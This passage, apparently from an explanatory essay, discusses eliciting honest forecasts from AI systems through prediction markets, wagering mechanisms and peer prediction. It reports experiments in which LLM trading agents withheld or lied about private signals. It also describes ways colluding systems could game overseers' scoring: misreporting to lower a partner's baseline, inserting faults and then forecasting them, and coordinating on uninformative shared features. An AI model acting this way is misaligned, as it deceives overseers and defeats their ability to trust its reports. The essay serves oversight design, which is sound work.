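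Galanis tested whether language models behave as this theory predicts. Three AI agents traded in turn, for three, six or nine rounds in total. Three hidden signals, each equally likely to be Yes or No, together determined whether a security paid out. The agents bought and sold shares under the logarithmic rule. For example, moving the price from 0.5 to 0.75 meant buying about 110 shares for £69, which would return £110 if the security paid out. Each prompt listed how various trades would move the price, so the agents did not have to calculate this.

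The first wave consisted of 1,772 markets in January 2026. It used eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, in twelve teams. All four securities were separable. The table gives the prices that ideal traders would set in the first three rounds if each honestly moved the price to its own probability.

| Structure | Each trader sees | Security pays if | Actual signals | Ideal prices | Median probability on the correct outcome |
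|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | One signal | At least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Near 1 |
| Medium | One signal | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Near 1 |
| Hard | One signal | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | The other two signals | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the very hard structure, the traders must learn from a price that doesn't move. The first trader sees that the second and third signals are Yes. The security then pays if the first signal is No, so the trader sets the price at 0.5. If it had seen two Nos, it would have set the price at 0, because exactly two Yeses would have been impossible. So everyone can now rule out that the second and third signals are both No.

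The second trader sees that the first and third signals are Yes, so its probability is also 0.5 and it leaves the price unchanged. If the third signal had been No, the second trader could have inferred that its own signal was Yes, which would have told it the answer, and it would have moved the price to 0 or 1. Because the price stays at 0.5, the third trader can conclude that its own signal is Yes. It sees two other Yeses, so it moves the price to 0.

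Galanis uses a voting test, also due to Ostrovsky, to show that this security is separable. Each trader votes −1 if it sees two Yeses, +4 if it sees one, and −10 if it sees none. With three, two, one or no Yeses among the signals, the votes total −3, +7, −2 and −30 respectively. The total is positive only when the security pays, and a security that passes such a test at every possible price is separable.

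The AI traders rarely solved this puzzle, although it is a version of the well-known one in which people guess the colour of their own hats. The models could describe the original when asked separately, but Galanis found no sign in their messages that any had connected the two. People also struggle with such chains of reasoning, and experiments suggest that most manage no more than about two steps.

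Some markets did much worse than the medians suggest. Across the first wave, the average squared error fell only from 0.274 at the starting price to 0.266 at the end. The 0.73 in the hard structure may also overstate how well the weaker teams reasoned. Their prices drifted to about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard structure, although the right answers were 1 and 0 respectively.

In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the next table, a market is "right" if its final price was within 0.1 of the true value, "undecided" if it was 0.4 to 0.6 away, and "badly wrong" if it was more than 0.9 away.

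| Structure | Right: January | Right: April | Undecided: January | Undecided: April | Badly wrong: January | Badly wrong: April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 3.9% | 0% | 5.8% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 4.6% | 0% | 15.2% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 8.3% | 8.3% | 26.4% | 18.8% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 37.6% | 66.0% | 30.3% | 10.4% |

The stronger models didn't solve the very hard structure more often, but they were confidently wrong less often. This still helps an overseer, who is unlikely to take a price of 0.5 to mean that the question is settled. Over all four structures, the average squared error fell from 0.277 at the start to 0.149. Models released since April may do better.

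The failures in the very hard structure don't seem to come mainly from bluffing. In a three-round market each agent trades only once, so it does best by trading honestly, yet these markets were no more accurate than longer ones. The agents seem to have had trouble working out what to infer when the price didn't move.

### What the traders told each other

In half of the market designs, the agents could also post public messages. Three honest messages would have solved any of the puzzles immediately, but allowing messages had no detectable effect on accuracy. The average logarithmic error was 5.18, and Galanis calculates that the experiment would probably have detected a change of 0.83. A large benefit from messages is therefore unlikely, at least for the January models.

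One reason may be that the agents often withheld their signals. Galanis used Gemini 3 Flash to judge whether each public message revealed the agent's signal, withheld it or stated the opposite. Agents were most guarded in the first round, and they withheld or lied more in the three harder structures than in the easy one. Public messages averaged 40 words, compared with 83.5 for the private notes agents wrote for their own later turns, but this is weaker evidence of concealment because an honest summary can also be short.

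The timing of the disclosures doesn't look like a well-planned strategy. Agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, which were the three possible lengths of a market. They did so in round 6 even in nine-round markets, where the agent trading in that round would trade again. The first and second traders revealed little more on their last turns than on earlier ones, although honesty could no longer hurt them by then. The third trader always acted in rounds 3, 6 and 9, so the pattern could also reflect that trader's place in the order.

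Telling agents to maximize their profit over all rounds had no clear effect on their honesty or on the market's accuracy. In a further 1,728 markets, Galanis told the agents what the first wave had found, including that public messages didn't affect accuracy. The agents then withheld or lied more, and the markets became no more accurate. So even when agents gain nothing by concealing evidence, an overseer should not assume they will share it just because they have a channel for it.

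### Wagering on a report

For systems that report only once, an overseer can ask for a wager along with each probability and use the wagers as weights in the pool. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, propose a family of such methods called WALLA. A model that reports p and wagers w receives

w(s − b − cw)

where s is its own score under a proper rule, b is a baseline that depends only on the other models' reports and wagers, and c is a constant. The model's own probability affects only s, so honesty is best for any positive wager. The best wager is A/(2c), where A is the amount by which the model expects to beat the baseline. A model that doesn't expect to beat it should wager nothing.

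Suppose the score is 1 − (p − y)², where y is the outcome, and c is 1/2, as in Luo and colleagues' experiments. One model has read a relevant file and assigns the event a probability of 0.9. Another has not read it and reports 0.5. By the first model's estimate, its expected score is 0.91 and the other's is 0.75, so it wagers 0.16. If the second model correctly judges the first to be better informed, it wagers nothing, and the pooled probability is 0.9.

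The baseline can be the average of the other models' scores or the score of their average prediction. Averaging the scores lets a model profit without risk. If two other models report 0.3 and 0.7 with equal wagers, their scores average 0.71 whatever happens. A model with no information about the event can report 0.5, score 0.75 either way, and profit from any small wager. Scoring the average prediction removes this opportunity, but a model may then earn more when another model's prediction improves, which a fair contest should not allow.

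Luo and colleagues tested WALLA on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They kept the models fixed and trained a small added network on past payouts to set how much each model wagered. In one test, four copies of a model answered medical questions, and only one copy received the relevant abstract. Plain averaging was right 72% of the time, WALLA 87%, and a method with access to all the models' internal states 88%.

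Wagers can be more useful than stated confidence. In another test, the private evidence often made the correct forecast less certain. Weighting the copies by their confidence then did worse than plain averaging, because the uninformed copies stated higher confidence. WALLA always gave the informed copy the largest weight.

These experiments show that learned wagers make good weights. They don't test whether a model would report honestly when it would gain by misreporting, because only the wagers were trained. The guarantee of honesty also requires each model to care only about its expected payout, with no aversion to risk and no stake in the overseer's decision. Each model must report once and act on its own, and the outcome must become known.

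### Systems that misreport together

The last condition fails if one company runs two of the systems. Suppose both systems believe the probability is 0.9. If they report honestly, neither expects to beat the other, so they earn nothing. But if one reports 0 with a tiny wager, it lowers the other's baseline to an expected score of 0.1. The other then has an expected advantage of 0.81, wagers that amount, and earns 0.33 on average, while its partner loses almost nothing. The overseer loses money, but the pooled probability stays close to 0.9, so its accuracy is barely affected.

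The same trick would not work under a market scoring rule. If the two systems are the only traders, their combined payment depends only on where the probability starts and ends, so they earn the most together by finishing at the probability their joint evidence supports. But if both would gain from the release of a faulty change, they could still agree to finish below the overseer's threshold.

Systems that can influence the outcome create a further problem. If an outcome has probability p, an honest forecaster's expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the outcome becomes more certain. A system asked for the probability that code contains a fault could, if it can edit the code, insert a fault, report 1 and receive a perfect score. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (2014) analyses two traders who also vote on the outcome. If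 the second is likely enough to trade, the first sets a price that lets them split the profit, and this price no longer reflects the expected outcome. In one example, any chance above about 5% is enough. An overseer should therefore avoid rewarding a system for forecasts about work that it can change.

### When nobody learns the outcome

Without known outcomes, the overseer can check whether a system's probabilities are coherent and whether they drift in a predictable direction. These tests catch careless misreporting, but a system can pass them by giving false reports that are consistent with each other, or by always reporting the base rate.

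Peer prediction scores a system against another system's report instead of the outcome. If the first code inspector found its warning sign, there is a 15% chance that the second found its own. If the first found nothing, the chance is 8.4%. An overseer who knows these figures can turn each report from the first inspector into a forecast of the second's report, and score that forecast with the Brier rule. If the second inspector is honest, the first does best by being honest too. But hiding its warning sign worsens its expected score by only (0.15 − 0.084)², or about 0.004, compared with 0.048 if the overseer could see whether the change was faulty.

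The inspectors can do better still if both always report that they found nothing. Each then has a penalty of about 0.007 per change, compared with an average of 0.082 when both are honest. Neither gains by being the first to report honestly again.

The overseer can remove this particular reward by giving points only for agreement above chance. Each inspector gains a point if the two reports on the same change match, and loses a point if its report matches the other's report on a different change. Two systems that both give the same report for every change now earn nothing. Honest inspectors match on 84.7% of changes and would match on 83.6% if their findings were unrelated, so they earn an average of about 0.011 points per change.

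Even this rule rewards agreement about anything both systems can see. If both reported a fault whenever a change had an odd serial number, their reports would always match on the same change and would match half the time on different changes. They would earn 0.5 per change, more than 40 times the reward for honest reporting, and their reports would contain no information about faults. If the serial numbers were hidden, the systems could still use other shared features, such as the length of a file. Language models with similar training might settle on the same feature without communicating.

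Peer prediction also fails with some complements, such as the two fair coins. Neither coin helps predict the other, so a system receives the same payment on average whether or not it reports its coin honestly.

An overseer that can investigate a few cases can do better by investigating a random 5% of changes and multiplying the scores on those by 20. Each system's expected score is then the same as if every outcome were known. The selection must not depend on the reports. If the overseer investigated only the changes it released, a system could avoid being scored by reporting a probability high enough to get the change blocked.

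When no investigation could settle some of the questions, the overseer can mix in similar ones whose answers it knows, such as questions about changes in which it has planted a fault. Scoring the systems on these encourages honesty on the rest only if the systems can't tell the two kinds apart.
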